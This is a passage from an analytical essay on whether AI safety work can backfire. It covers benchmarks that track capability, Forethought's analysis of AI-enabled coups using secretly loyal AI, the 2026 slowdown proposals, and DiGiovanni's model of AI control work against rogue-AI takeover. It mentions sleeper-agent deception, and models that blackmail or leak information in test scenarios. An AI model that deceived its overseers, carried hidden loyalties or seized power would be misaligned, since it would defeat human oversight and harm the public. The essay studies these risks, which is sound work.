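Without the limit, extra safety work makes survival less likely, because the developer responds with a much more capable system. With the limit, safety work is harmful at first and helpful later. Trammell sees the same pattern in aviation. Hardly anyone would fly if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the first prototypes did, so there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once flying was common, further improvements made each flight much safer.

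So safety work is most likely to backfire when developers would rather have no AI than a catastrophe and are holding back a lot for fear of one. A commenter doubted that developers were holding back much. Trammell agreed that there was little restraint at the time, but thought this had a good chance of changing. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are a sign of some restraint, though pauses of a few weeks are far from the extreme case in his model.

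Trammell notes that studies of safety improvements usually find some benefit. However, people may take years to adjust to a safer system, and a short study would miss that. He also makes an exception for tests that show developers a system is more dangerous than they thought, because these should make developers more cautious.

A safety test that misses a danger could lead developers to take risks they would otherwise have avoided. After its 2026 incidents, Anthropic said that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". This shows that a careful developer's tests can miss something serious, but not that the tests led Anthropic to take more risks. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues for that link using earlier disasters, such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, in which organisations underestimated risks. It warns that AI developers make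 a similar mistake when they treat a good benchmark score as proof of safety. The comparison makes complacency plausible, but it doesn't show how common it is in AI companies.

Safety work might also do harm by postponing a failure. *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024) compares it to giving chalk to a rock climber who is certain to fall. The chalk helps her climb higher, so she falls further. If an AI system is certain to fail, and will do more damage the more powerful it is, then a measure that delays the failure makes things worse. This can be true even if failure isn't certain. If a later failure would be ten times as bad as an early one, the measure has to prevent failure altogether more than 90 per cent of the time to be worthwhile. But the argument assumes that a small early failure would stop AI development. Developers would probably fix the fault and carry on, in which case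 the early failure would prevent the later one only if people learned enough from it.

### Benchmarks that track capability

A safety benchmark can give false reassurance if its score rises whenever models become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked how closely various safety benchmarks followed it. MT-Bench, a common measure of how well a model's answers match human preferences, had a 79 per cent correlation with capability, higher than the average correlation among the capability tests themselves (about 68 per cent). Many other safety benchmarks were also highly correlated with capability, so a developer could present a more capable model as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues recommended reporting this correlation for new safety benchmarks.

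Later work found less uniform results. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work. Its correlation with a test of general knowledge was 0.71 under one scoring method and 0.16 under another. On R-Judge's headline measure, always answering "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models with valid results. A small Llama model was the best of 18 models at not completing harmful tasks and the worst at recognising harmless records. In fictional scenarios that tempted models to blackmail someone or leak information, the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers, found that more capable models were generally safer but still made unsafe decisions.

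A correlation across models means that a project may be less beneficial than a rising benchmark score suggests, and that a developer who relies on one score has little reason for confidence. It does not show that safety research speeds up capabilities.

### How small the speed-up has to be

An illustrative example shows how a small speed-up can change the sign of a project. Suppose the project lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points if we ignore its effect on timing. It also brings powerful AI forward by 0 to 0.1 years, and each year of earlier arrival adds 0 to 2 percentage points of risk. Then

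net reduction in risk = direct benefit − (speed-up × added risk per year)

The project adds between 0 and 0.2 points of risk. Overall, it lowers the risk by 0.1 points in the best case and raises it by 0.19 points in the worst. If the foundation director's credal set includes both cases, it is indeterminate whether the project lowers or raises the risk.

She could settle the question by learning more about the speed-up. If she knew it was under 0.005 years, or about two days, it would add less than 0.01 points of risk even at the highest risk per year, and the project would lower the overall risk on every function. Learning that each year of earlier arrival adds less than 0.1 points would also settle it. Learning about the benefit alone would not be enough, because the benefit would have to exceed 0.2 points, twice the top of its range.

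A two-day limit is hard to meet. If Christiano's "few days" means three, the harm at 2 points a year is 0.016 points, more than the smallest benefit in the example. The one to four weeks he gave for ChatGPT would mean between 0.04 and 0.15 points of harm. But a project with that much influence on AI development might also have a much larger benefit.

Different evidence bears on each range:

- **Direct benefit.** Researchers can plant known faults in models and see whether a method finds them. They can also check whether developers use it.
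- **Speed-up.** It helps to know whether other teams were close to the same method, and how much worse a product is without it. A project that only produces a test for one kind of failure may have little effect on sales.
- **Added risk per year.** This depends on how much safety research needs serial time, and on whether developers and governments use extra time well. It is the hardest to observe, since powerful AI will arrive only once.

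The calculation treats the three ranges as independent, so it can combine the smallest benefit with the largest speed-up and the highest risk per year. Some of those combinations may be unreasonable. If an extra year before powerful AI is very valuable, that is probably because safety research achieves a lot in a year, in which case this project should achieve more too. Suppose the direct benefit rises steadily from 0.01 points, when earlier arrival adds no risk, to 0.1 points, when each year of earlier arrival adds 2 points. The worst case is then a risk increase of 0.1 points instead of 0.19. The project lowers the risk on every probability function if the speed-up is under 0.05 years, or 18 days.

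The RLHF dispute suggests another link between the benefit and the speed-up. A commenter argued that Christiano's work had made no difference if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and had done harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters, and that the harm has to be compared with the benefits. If others would soon have developed the method, both the benefit and the speed-up are smaller than they look. A director who knows this can rule out some of the extreme combinations, but not always the worst one, a tiny benefit with a large speed-up. A method that makes chatbots more pleasant and does little else might have that combination.

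### Publications that are helpful or harmless

Even if it is indeterminate whether many projects do more good than harm, nobody might have reason to oppose some of the others. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended this idea in a forum discussion in October 2021. MichaelStJules (2021), in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*, had asked why we should expect safety work to reduce s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. He thought an AI system with random goals might leave no suffering behind, while one with goals closer to human ones might create many more beings who could suffer.

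Byrnes compared safety research to preparing for a board game. One team spends an hour studying the rules, while an equally skilled team throws the rulebook away and watches television. Neither has any feedback yet, and the first team's plans might turn out badly, but Byrnes would still bet on the first team. He thought a great deal of safety research was similarly better than improvising. The comparison leaves out how other people might use the research, which could help them build more dangerous AI.

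MichaelStJules was less optimistic. He quoted Luke Muehlhauser of the funder Open Philanthropy, who said that whenever he investigated an AI-related intervention, he found it "nearly as likely to be net-negative as net-positive". Muehlhauser mostly funded things like knowledge and talent pipelines. Byrnes replied that Muehlhauser worked mainly on governance, where Byrnes expected more projects to have serious downsides.

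Byrnes then proposed that some technical publications are positive under some plausible beliefs and values and harmless under all of them, so people can publish them without settling their other disagreements. His example was an analysis of what would happen if a cosmic ray flipped a bit in a computer and caused a system meant to minimise suffering to maximise it instead. He suspected that his main disagreement with MichaelStJules was about how much research is like this, and MichaelStJules agreed. Byrnes thought most technical work is, while MichaelStJules thought the share was much smaller.

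Publishing such a paper would be better than the baseline under the definition Kollin and colleagues use, but it would not be robustly positive, because the two options are equally good on some functions.

An exact tie is also easy to break. Suppose an analysis is worth 3 units on one function and 0 on another, and the researcher could have spent the time on something worth 1 unit on both. The analysis is then 2 units better than the alternative on the first function and 1 unit worse on the second. This alternative matters when she is deciding whether to start. If she has already written the paper, publishing it takes almost no time, so Byrnes's claim is much more plausible.

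MichaelStJules pointed out that publishing a paper might draw attention away from someone else's priorities, though it might also increase cooperation. The paper could also make a developer slightly too confident. On a probability function where the paper has no direct benefit, any net harm from these indirect effects makes publishing worse than not publishing.

Byrnes thought it would be a mistake to give up a good project over such remote possibilities, just as a firefighter does not stop to wonder what might happen if the wall gets wet. He would drop a project with a clear, specific and strong benefit only for a comparably clear, specific and strong harm. MichaelStJules accepted that long chains of cause and effect are more fragile and might deserve less weight. That fragility is a good reason to leave out probability functions on which a far-fetched harm outweighs a strong benefit. It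 gives less support to the bit-flip analysis, because the accident that analysis guards against is itself unlikely, and MichaelStJules thought the accident would be easy to avoid.

For publications with real downsides, Byrnes suggested looking for changes that would remove the risk and keep the benefit. For instance, a researcher who had found a way to make models more reliable could publish the test that revealed the fault and leave out the training method that improved the models.

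## Safety measures that shift power or raise other risks

An AI system that reliably obeys people is less likely to seize power for itself but more useful to a person who wants to seize power. The director's grant for control research could have both effects. If the research succeeds, whoever runs a system can stop it from pursuing its own goals. The methods would work equally well for a careful company, a general planning a coup, or a thief who has stolen the system.

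A coup of this kind could be nearly as bad as an AI catastrophe, though it would not be one, because a few people would still control the future. A grant that made such a coup more likely might therefore fail the condition of implementation robustness.

A harm that is no likelier than the opposite benefit cancels out, as in Greaves's example of the old lady crossing the road. The director's credal set should include a function on which a harm outweighs the safety measure's benefit only if some mechanism makes that harm likelier than its opposite and the evidence allows it to be larger than the measure's benefit.

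### Coups with obedient AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to follow their orders and officials to run their ministries. Established democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be. AI systems that can do the work of soldiers and officials would remove the need for human support.

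A head of state could insist that military robots obey him, perhaps in a crisis when there is little time to object. The head of an AI company could have its systems built to be secretly loyal to him, and order each generation to pass that loyalty to the next until one controls an army's drones. Or a few people could keep the best systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, design weapons or hack the army's existing robots. Controlling part of the army might be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep other forces from intervening.

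Forethought argues that the risk of an AI-enabled coup exists whether or not people learn to align AI, so safety work doesn't always add to it. Few people would attempt a coup with systems that are obviously misaligned. If the systems seem loyal but have hidden goals, someone may use them in a coup and later lose power to them. If they really are loyal, the leader of the coup stays in charge. Safety work that turns obviously unreliable systems into loyal ones therefore makes coups more likely. Work that removes hidden goals from systems that already seem loyal may barely change the chance of an attempt, but a successful coup would leave a person in power instead of an AI.

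A commenter on the forum version, *AI-enabled coups*, thought that an attempted coup would also help misaligned AI take over, since the plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power and couldn't easily use people to control those systems. If so, preventing coups also makes an AI takeover less likely.

The evidence is of little help in estimating how large the risk is. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them, but Forethought describes the deception developers can currently train into AI as basic and easy to discover. A coup would need far more capable systems.

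Suppose the director's grant lowers the probability of an AI takeover by 0.1 percentage points, and a permanent dictatorship would lose half as much value as a takeover. The grant then does harm overall if it raises the probability of such a dictatorship by more than 0.2 points. A reasonable person could believe that research aimed mainly at making AI obedient would raise it that much. Companies already have reason to make their products obedient, but that reduces the grant's benefit as well as its harm. It is much harder to believe that research on detecting hidden goals would do so much harm, because the same methods could reveal whether an AI is secretly loyal to particular people.

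Forethought thinks that safeguards could make the risk of an AI-enabled coup very low if work on them starts in time. Developers would train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties. Outside auditors would examine the models and their training data, and security measures would have to work even against senior executives. Armies would buy AI from several suppliers, and no one person would command enough of it to stage a coup. A determined leader could remove some of these safeguards, but removing others, such as the terms of a contract between a company and a government, would require someone else's consent. Some would-be dictators might also act only if they had an easy opportunity, which the safeguards would make less likely.

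Forethought says its rules for the use of AI "seem robustly positive", but some of them also create risks. A military AI system that refuses illegal orders has to judge which orders are illegal, and if its judgement is poor, it may refuse a legitimate order to stop. Forethought therefore suggests an off-switch that does not depend on the system's judgement. A committee could rule on unclear cases, but if AI systems deferred to it completely, the committee could stage a coup itself. Rules against building secretly loyal AI systems could also obstruct safety researchers, who may need to build them to learn how to detect them.

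### The 2026 proposals to slow down

Deliberately slowing AI development raises a larger question of power, because somebody has to decide who slows down and check that they do. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement about slowing down (Fortune, 2026). Signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to the text Zvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one. They said each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

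The statement used the phrase "pace the frontier". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes this to mean moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed doing it in three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
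- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Training would continue during the slowdown. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes one version, in which a model that reached a set level of capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance or be sold. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that it could not overtake the United States during the slowdown.

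OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators too. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, however, President Trump refused on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and China called the plan a "Cold War playbook".

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) sets out principles for a US law and describes what Anthropic was already doing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) contrasts his plan with a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders.

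| Measure | Who it would bind | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Anthropic, voluntarily | For 14 days after training, a new frontier model does no research aimed at making later models more capable |
| Training delay | Anthropic, voluntarily | Training of the next model starts at least six weeks late, in January instead of November |
| Legal waiting period | Frontier companies in the US | 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help develop its successors |
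| Casar–Sanders bill | Developers in the US | A permanent ban on superintelligent AI |

Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* suggests a law may be more likely under the new Congress, which has a Democratic majority, but Trump could veto it.

### Time for safety work and time for rivals

The case for slowing down, according to *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, is that developers will fail if they don't have enough time at each stage to make the next one safe. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He believes researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that "an extra year or two" of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

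The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the 14-day wait is far too short to help. He supposes that Anthropic is six model generations away from dangerously capable AI. Six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, which is close to what Amodei hopes for. But these figures are upper limits, because researchers could use older models to keep improving AI during each wait.

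There is some evidence that Anthropic is using its time. Punto Informatico reports that six researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, have been working with Anthropic since mid-October, and that Anthropic has found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators have not received the full access that companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

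The most familiar objection is that a careful company that slows down lets a careless one get ahead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likens the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off if they all held back, but each does better by carrying on. How much a company loses by holding back alone depends on how close its rivals are. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei said that only a few months usually separate the leading US companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but less than a quarter of a six-month lead over a Chinese one.

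Suppose two companies are equally likely to be the first to build dangerously capable AI. The risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent if the careful company is first and 15 per cent if its rival is, so the overall risk is 10 per cent. The careful company then delays and uses the time to cut the risk from its own AI to 4.5 per cent. If the delay lowers its chance of being first by more than about 2.4 percentage points, the overall risk goes up. If the risk from the rival's AI were 6 per cent instead of 15, the careful company's chance of being first could fall by almost 17 points before the delay raised the overall risk.

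The first case is plausible enough to belong in the director's credal set when she considers paying for a campaign to make one company slow down. It is a poor reason to oppose a slowdown that binds both companies, because neither gains on the other. The argument is also convenient for companies, since each probably thinks it is the careful one.

A company that slows down may also influence its rivals for the better. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", and OpenAI, for example, followed Anthropic on evaluators. But a company has more influence when it is ahead, and Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November, so Amodei's September essay didn't stop the race. The releases can't have been a response to Anthropic's training delay, however, because he didn't announce it until 30 November.

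### Who controls the brakes

A law that limits AI development gives somebody the authority to apply it. Freedom Bunker quotes an AI entrepreneur, Brivael Le Pogam, who complains that Amodei talks a lot about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could stop it. Le Pogam also expects the largest companies, which can afford the most lawyers, to write the rules and shut out competitors. A government might go further and merge the leading companies' work into one national project. Forethought thinks such a project could reduce racing and protect AI systems from theft, but would make a coup more likely because nobody outside it would know enough to check its systems for secret loyalties, and the army might depend on it as the only supplier.

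However, slowing down does not require a single project. If several companies have to wait equally long, none can easily build the overwhelming lead that Forethought considers most dangerous, so the measure could make coups less likely. The effect depends on whether a measure restricts public release or internal use. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models while it improves its ability to detect misuse. If a company uses a powerful system internally but withholds it from everyone else, the gap in power between its leaders and the public grows. A 14-day limit on internal use narrows that gap.

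One can reasonably include a credence function on which a national project does more harm than good, because the feature that makes the project so secure also makes it hard for outsiders to check. The case against a waiting period with several independent evaluators is weaker. A regulator could still abuse its power to extend the wait, but the power to delay a company's research is much smaller than the power to command its AI systems.

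A halt on training larger models could also lead to a sudden jump in the computing power used for training when it ends, if manufacturers keep making chips in the meantime. If the computing power available for training doubles every year, a developer could train a model with four times as much after a two-year halt, and safety researchers would have no chance to study models of intermediate scale first. After a six-week delay, the increase would be about 8 per cent.

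The mechanism is real, but it cannot easily make a short delay harmful on balance. Even after a long halt, developers would probably have no more computing power than they would have had without it. The danger is that they would reach the same point more abruptly, perhaps before anyone had learned much from the halt. Governments could reduce this danger by limiting chip production or by lifting the restrictions gradually, through a series of checkpoints. If a halt is long and likely to end all at once, the set should include a probability function on which it does more harm than good for this reason. There is little reason to include such a function for the waiting periods in Amodei's plan.

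### When war becomes more likely

A slowdown that lowers the risk from AI could raise the risk of a war between great powers. If the United States slows down but restricts China's access to chips to stay ahead, China may regard the restrictions as an attack on its economy and security. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for overlooking this "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another. The result may be an arms race or a war that neither country wanted. An agreement to halt AI would also be dangerous if one side suspected the other of cheating and considered bombing its data centres.

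To compare the risks, the director needs to know how much lasting damage a war would do. Suppose a slowdown lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points. If a war would do 5 per cent as much lasting damage as the catastrophe, the slowdown would have to make war 10 points more likely to cancel the benefit. If a war would do half as much damage, 1 point would be enough.

A waiting period for American companies threatens nobody, so ten points seems far too much to expect from it. One point is not absurd for a plan that relies on force or severe economic pressure to hold China back. There is little evidence either way. Alberto reports that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development. But that same month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei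 welcomed.

A race also carries a risk of war, because a country that expects its enemy to gain a decisive advantage from AI next year has a reason to attack this year. An agreed slowdown would weaken that reason. This is part of a broader argument that better cooperation reduces the risks together. If governments can check each other's AI projects, they have less need to race and less cause to suspect an attack. Inspectors who look for misaligned behaviour may also find secret loyalties. Forethought recommends sharing information among companies, legislators, independent auditors and, where possible, allied countries. It adds that even powerful leaders have a reason to support such protections, since none of them knows who would be in a position to seize power.

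If the argument is right, the director should not combine the largest plausible fall in AI risk with the largest plausible rise in the risk of war, at least for a slowdown by voluntary agreement, because an agreement good enough to achieve the first would probably prevent the second. But a project that aims at cooperation may not produce it. Talks may collapse in mutual accusations, or one side may sign and cheat in secret. The argument also does not support a slowdown that one country imposes on another. Zvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if it included all the relevant parties. Amodei's answer would show how far his opposition rests on fear of losing the race, rather than on the other reasons he cites, which are AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely.

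### AI systems that may have interests

If some AI systems can suffer, or have preferences that matter morally, measures that protect humans may harm them. Control research involves confining systems, watching them constantly and deceiving them in tests. Developers also retrain systems whose goals they dislike and shut down those they can't correct. Doing any of this to a person without consent would be seriously wrong, but it may do no wrong to a system that has no experiences, and nobody knows how to tell for certain which systems, if any, have them.

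Forethought estimates that AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies of their AI systems by 2030. Suppose that $1 billion of safety work leads every company to adopt strict controls, which cover a billion copies in total for ten years. Suppose also that there is a 1 per cent chance that these systems have interests, and that if they do, each year under the controls harms a copy as much as losing a tenth of a year of good life would harm a human. The expected harm is then equivalent to losing ten million years of good human life.

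Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate for AI safety work, with their most restricted figure for the size of the future, implies that the same spending saves a billion lives in expectation, which far outweighs the harm to the AI systems. On their deliberately pessimistic figures, the spending saves only 10,000 lives, or perhaps 700,000 years of life, and the harm is much larger than the benefit. So this harm could make the work net negative, but only on credence functions where the work achieves very little, and Greaves and MacAskill consider those functions unreasonable.

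The comparison changes if the controls become permanent. Methods that keep AI systems obedient could help establish a civilization that treats them as property for as long as it lasts. If the systems have interests, the harm, like the benefit, would grow with the size of the future. The mechanism is familiar, since people who profit from obedient workers have a motive not to ask whether the workers mind. However, there is no evidence about how long such a practice would last, or how much the director's grant would contribute to it.

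Some measures might serve both humans and AI systems. A slowdown gives researchers time to find out whether AI systems have interests before companies run billions of them. Better methods for understanding what happens inside a model could reveal distress as well as hidden goals. And a system with interests would have less reason to resist people who had treated it well. But if developers suspect that a system is dangerous and can also suffer, they may be unable to protect people without harming it.

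## A worked model of one safety intervention

In a case study from June 2025, DiGiovanni models work on keeping advanced AI under human control, an intervention much like the director's grant. He adds up its benefits and the harms it could cause, including complacency, faster AI progress and war, and concludes that the sign of the sum is indeterminate.

### Four futures and their ranges

The model has four possible futures, which DiGiovanni treats as attractor states. In the first three, a civilization from Earth settles permanently on somebody's values and then starts to colonize space.

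| Future | Whose values last | Change in probability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue | AI systems that have taken power from humans | −0.02 to +0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent | Relatively benevolent humans | −0.005 to +0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent | Relatively malevolent humans | Whatever makes the four changes sum to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Other | Every other possibility | −0.021 to +0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

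The third column gives the effect of the control work, so −0.02 means the work lowers the probability of Rogue by two percentage points. Rogue's value is defined to run from 0 to 1, which sets the unit for the other values. The values are meant to be a typical longtermist's, though DiGiovanni thinks any impartial values would lead to the same conclusion.

Rogue involves a permanent loss of human control, whether or not the AI systems also kill everyone. A future in which AI systems cause human extinction but never leave Earth belongs to Other instead, along with wars that end civilization and everything nobody has thought of.

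DiGiovanni calls the ranges "wild guesses" and admits that the exact numbers are arbitrary, but he thinks nobody has reason to narrow them further. Two percentage points would be an enormous effect for one project, since the director's grant lowered the risk by six in ten million even under her optimistic function. But dividing every change in probability by a million would shrink the gain by the same factor without changing its sign.

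A future as broad as Rogue has a range of values because it includes many different worlds. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, the AI systems fill the reachable universe with paperclips, and in another they leave humans 1 per cent of it. Given that Rogue happens, one probability function in the credal set might put 80 per cent on the first world and 20 per cent on the second, while another reverses the figures. If the paperclip world were worth 0 and the other were worth 1, Rogue would be worth 0.2 under the first function and 0.8 under the second.

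### Six calculations

DiGiovanni works out the gain for six combinations of inputs from these ranges, arranged in three pairs. Within each pair he changes one or two inputs, and the sign of the gain changes with them. The first combination is favourable to the work:

| Future | Change in probability | Value | Contribution to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 |
| Benevolent | +0.010 | 2.0 | +0.0200 |
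| Malevolent | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 |
| Other | +0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | | +0.0058 |

Rogue contributes a loss because it has a positive value and the work makes it less likely. If Benevolent is worth 0.2 instead of 2.0, its contribution falls to +0.0020 and the total becomes −0.0122. The total is negative because Benevolent is now worth less than Rogue, even though the work changes their probabilities by the same amounts as before.

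DiGiovanni uses this pair to illustrate a failure of outcome robustness, which depends on whether Benevolent is better than Rogue. But with the other inputs unchanged, the gain is positive only if Benevolent is worth more than 1.42, about twice as much as Rogue, because only half of the probability that leaves Rogue goes to Benevolent and nearly all the rest goes to Other, which is worth nothing here. If both percentage points went to Benevolent, the gains would be +0.026 and −0.010. The sign would still change, so the example would still support his point.

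The other two pairs keep the values fixed and change what the work does.

| | Rogue | Benevolent | Malevolent | Other | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second pair: values | 0 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 | |
| Work lowers Rogue | −0.005 | +0.010 | +0.005 | −0.010 | +0.0005 |
| Work raises Rogue | +0.005 | +0.010 | +0.005 | −0.020 | −0.0045 |
| Third pair: values | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.2 | |
| Benevolent replaces Rogue | −0.002 | +0.0020 | 0 | 0 | +0.0010 |
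| Mostly Other replaces Rogue | −0.002 | +0.0004 | 0 | +0.0016 | −0.0003 |

The rows of the second pair differ in how the work changes the probabilities of Rogue and Other. In the lower row, the work fails the first part of implementation robustness because it makes Rogue more likely, perhaps by making AI companies complacent.

Even so, a higher chance of Rogue is bad only if Rogue replaces something better. In the lower row, the extra percentage point of Rogue comes from Other, which is worth 0.5. If it had come from Malevolent instead, the gain would have been +0.0015, which is better than in the row where Rogue became less likely.

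In the third pair, the work lowers the probability of Rogue by the same amount in both rows, but the rows differ in where that probability goes. In the lower row, four-fifths of it goes to Other, as it might if the work intensified a race that ended in war. This fails the second part of implementation robustness, because a side effect outweighs the intended benefit. With these values, the work needs at least 37.5 per cent of the probability taken from Rogue to go to Benevolent to break even.

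### A small leak to a much worse future

DiGiovanni has a simpler example of such a failure that doesn't depend on pessimism about AI control or benevolent humans. Suppose an agent knows that an action moves 10 percentage points of probability from Rogue to Benevolent and 1 point from Rogue to Malevolent. She is sure that Benevolent is better than Rogue and Rogue is better than Malevolent, but she doesn't know by how much.

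If B, R and M are the values of the three futures, then

gain = 0.10 × (B − R) − 0.01 × (R − M)

The first term is the benefit of replacing Rogue with Benevolent, and the second is the harm of replacing it with Malevolent. The harm is larger when

R − M > 10 × (B − R)

So the action is harmful in expectation if the gap between Rogue and Malevolent is more than ten times the gap between Benevolent and Rogue. The threshold is ten because one probability shift is ten times the other, so the same condition would apply to a project that shifted the probabilities by a tenth and a hundredth of a point.

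DiGiovanni's ranges allow this. If Rogue is worth 1, Benevolent 1.1 and Malevolent −0.5, the benefit is 0.010 and the harm 0.015, a net loss of 0.005. If the credal set contains both that combination and one on which Benevolent is worth 2, the sign of the net effect is indeterminate.

Someone could reasonably hold the first combination of values. She might think that cruelty is the main thing that could ruin the future, and that AI systems with odd goals would be no crueller than decent people. She would then care a lot about keeping malevolent people out of power and very little about whether humans or AI systems were in charge.

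However, the example gives no reason to doubt that the action is positive to someone who is sure that Rogue is worth nothing. With R at 0, Malevolent is at most 0.5 below Rogue on DiGiovanni's ranges, and Benevolent is at least 0.2 above it. The action then gains at least 0.015 on every function.

### Whether the ranges assume the conclusion

The result of the six calculations is easy to predict, because DiGiovanni has in effect put both kinds of failure into the model as inputs. The range for Rogue's probability includes increases, and the ranges for the values of Rogue and Benevolent overlap.

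The calculations are still useful, because the total can be positive throughout even when one input can be positive or negative. Suppose a project always moved one percentage point from Malevolent to Benevolent, but on some functions also moved a tenth of a point from Benevolent to Rogue. It would sometimes make Rogue more likely, yet it would be better than the baseline on every combination of DiGiovanni's values. His calculations show that, under his ranges, the total itself can be positive or negative.

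The six calculations show that the comparison depends on the choice of inputs, but they can't show that the ranges are right. *The Learning Trap*, an essay that tests DiGiovanni's wider argument on simulated agents, concedes that no toy model can establish whether our real understanding is too coarse for us to compare actions. In a 2026 summary of his argument, DiGiovanni lists the case study as a formal example that supports his claim about how imprecise our estimates should be. He considers our understanding too coarse when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. Whether the choice of inputs is arbitrary depends on the evidence about each one, and a reader who thinks the evidence rules out the unfavourable inputs has no reason to change her mind.

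DiGiovanni anticipates the complaint that his ranges are arbitrary, and asks why anyone would respond by making an even more arbitrary guess. That is a fair reply to someone who wants to replace each range with a single number. But a critic might propose a different range instead. She might say that the control work changes the probability of Rogue by between −0.02 and −0.001. Her range spans a factor of 20, so she isn't claiming much precision. Unlike DiGiovanni, she thinks no reasonable probability function implies that the work makes things worse, and he needs evidence about backfire to answer her.

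Someone with precise probabilities could also accept all of DiGiovanni's ranges and still do the work. If she used the midpoint of each range, the work would lower the probability of Rogue by half a percentage point and raise the probabilities of Benevolent and Other by a quarter point each. Rogue would be worth 0.5, Benevolent 1.1 and Other 0.65, so the expected gain would be about 0.0019. DiGiovanni rejects this kind of averaging.

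The director couldn't settle the sign either by learning only how the work changes the probabilities of different futures, or only how good those futures would be. If she knew that the midpoints were the true changes in probability, the gain could still be anywhere from −0.005 to about +0.009, depending on the values. If she knew that the midpoints were the true values, the gain could be anywhere from about −0.038 to +0.042.

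### Inputs that belong together

A more serious criticism is that the model allows combinations of inputs that nobody would believe together. For simplicity, DiGiovanni assumes that how one future would turn out is independent of how the others would. He also allows any set of values to be paired with any set of probability changes.

If we take each range separately and choose the inputs that give the smallest and largest totals, the gain runs from −0.0845 to +0.092. In the worst case, the control work makes Rogue, Benevolent and Other all less likely and adds 4.6 percentage points to Malevolent. In the best case, it takes 4.6 points from Malevolent and adds 1 point to Rogue. Few people, if any, support control work because they expect it to have those effects.

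DiGiovanni's six combinations are much more moderate. None changes the probability of Malevolent by more than half a percentage point, so his argument doesn't rest on the extremes. But some of his inputs fit together better than others.

The changes in probability are one example. He chose the range for Benevolent by reasoning that if control work prevents AI systems from taking power, benevolent humans may well end up in charge, and that the reverse may happen if the work causes a takeover. The numbers fit this reasoning, since the range for Benevolent is exactly half the range for Rogue with the sign reversed. But the reasoning implies that Benevolent should become less likely when Rogue becomes more likely, and in the lower row of the second pair both become more likely. Both could become more likely if the work prevented a war and so made every future with space colonization more likely,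 but that requires an extra assumption.

Suppose we rule out such combinations by requiring that any probability removed from Rogue be split equally between Benevolent and Other, and that any probability added to Rogue be taken equally from both. The gain then ranges from −0.020 to +0.035. This range is less than a third as wide as before, but the gain could still be negative or positive.

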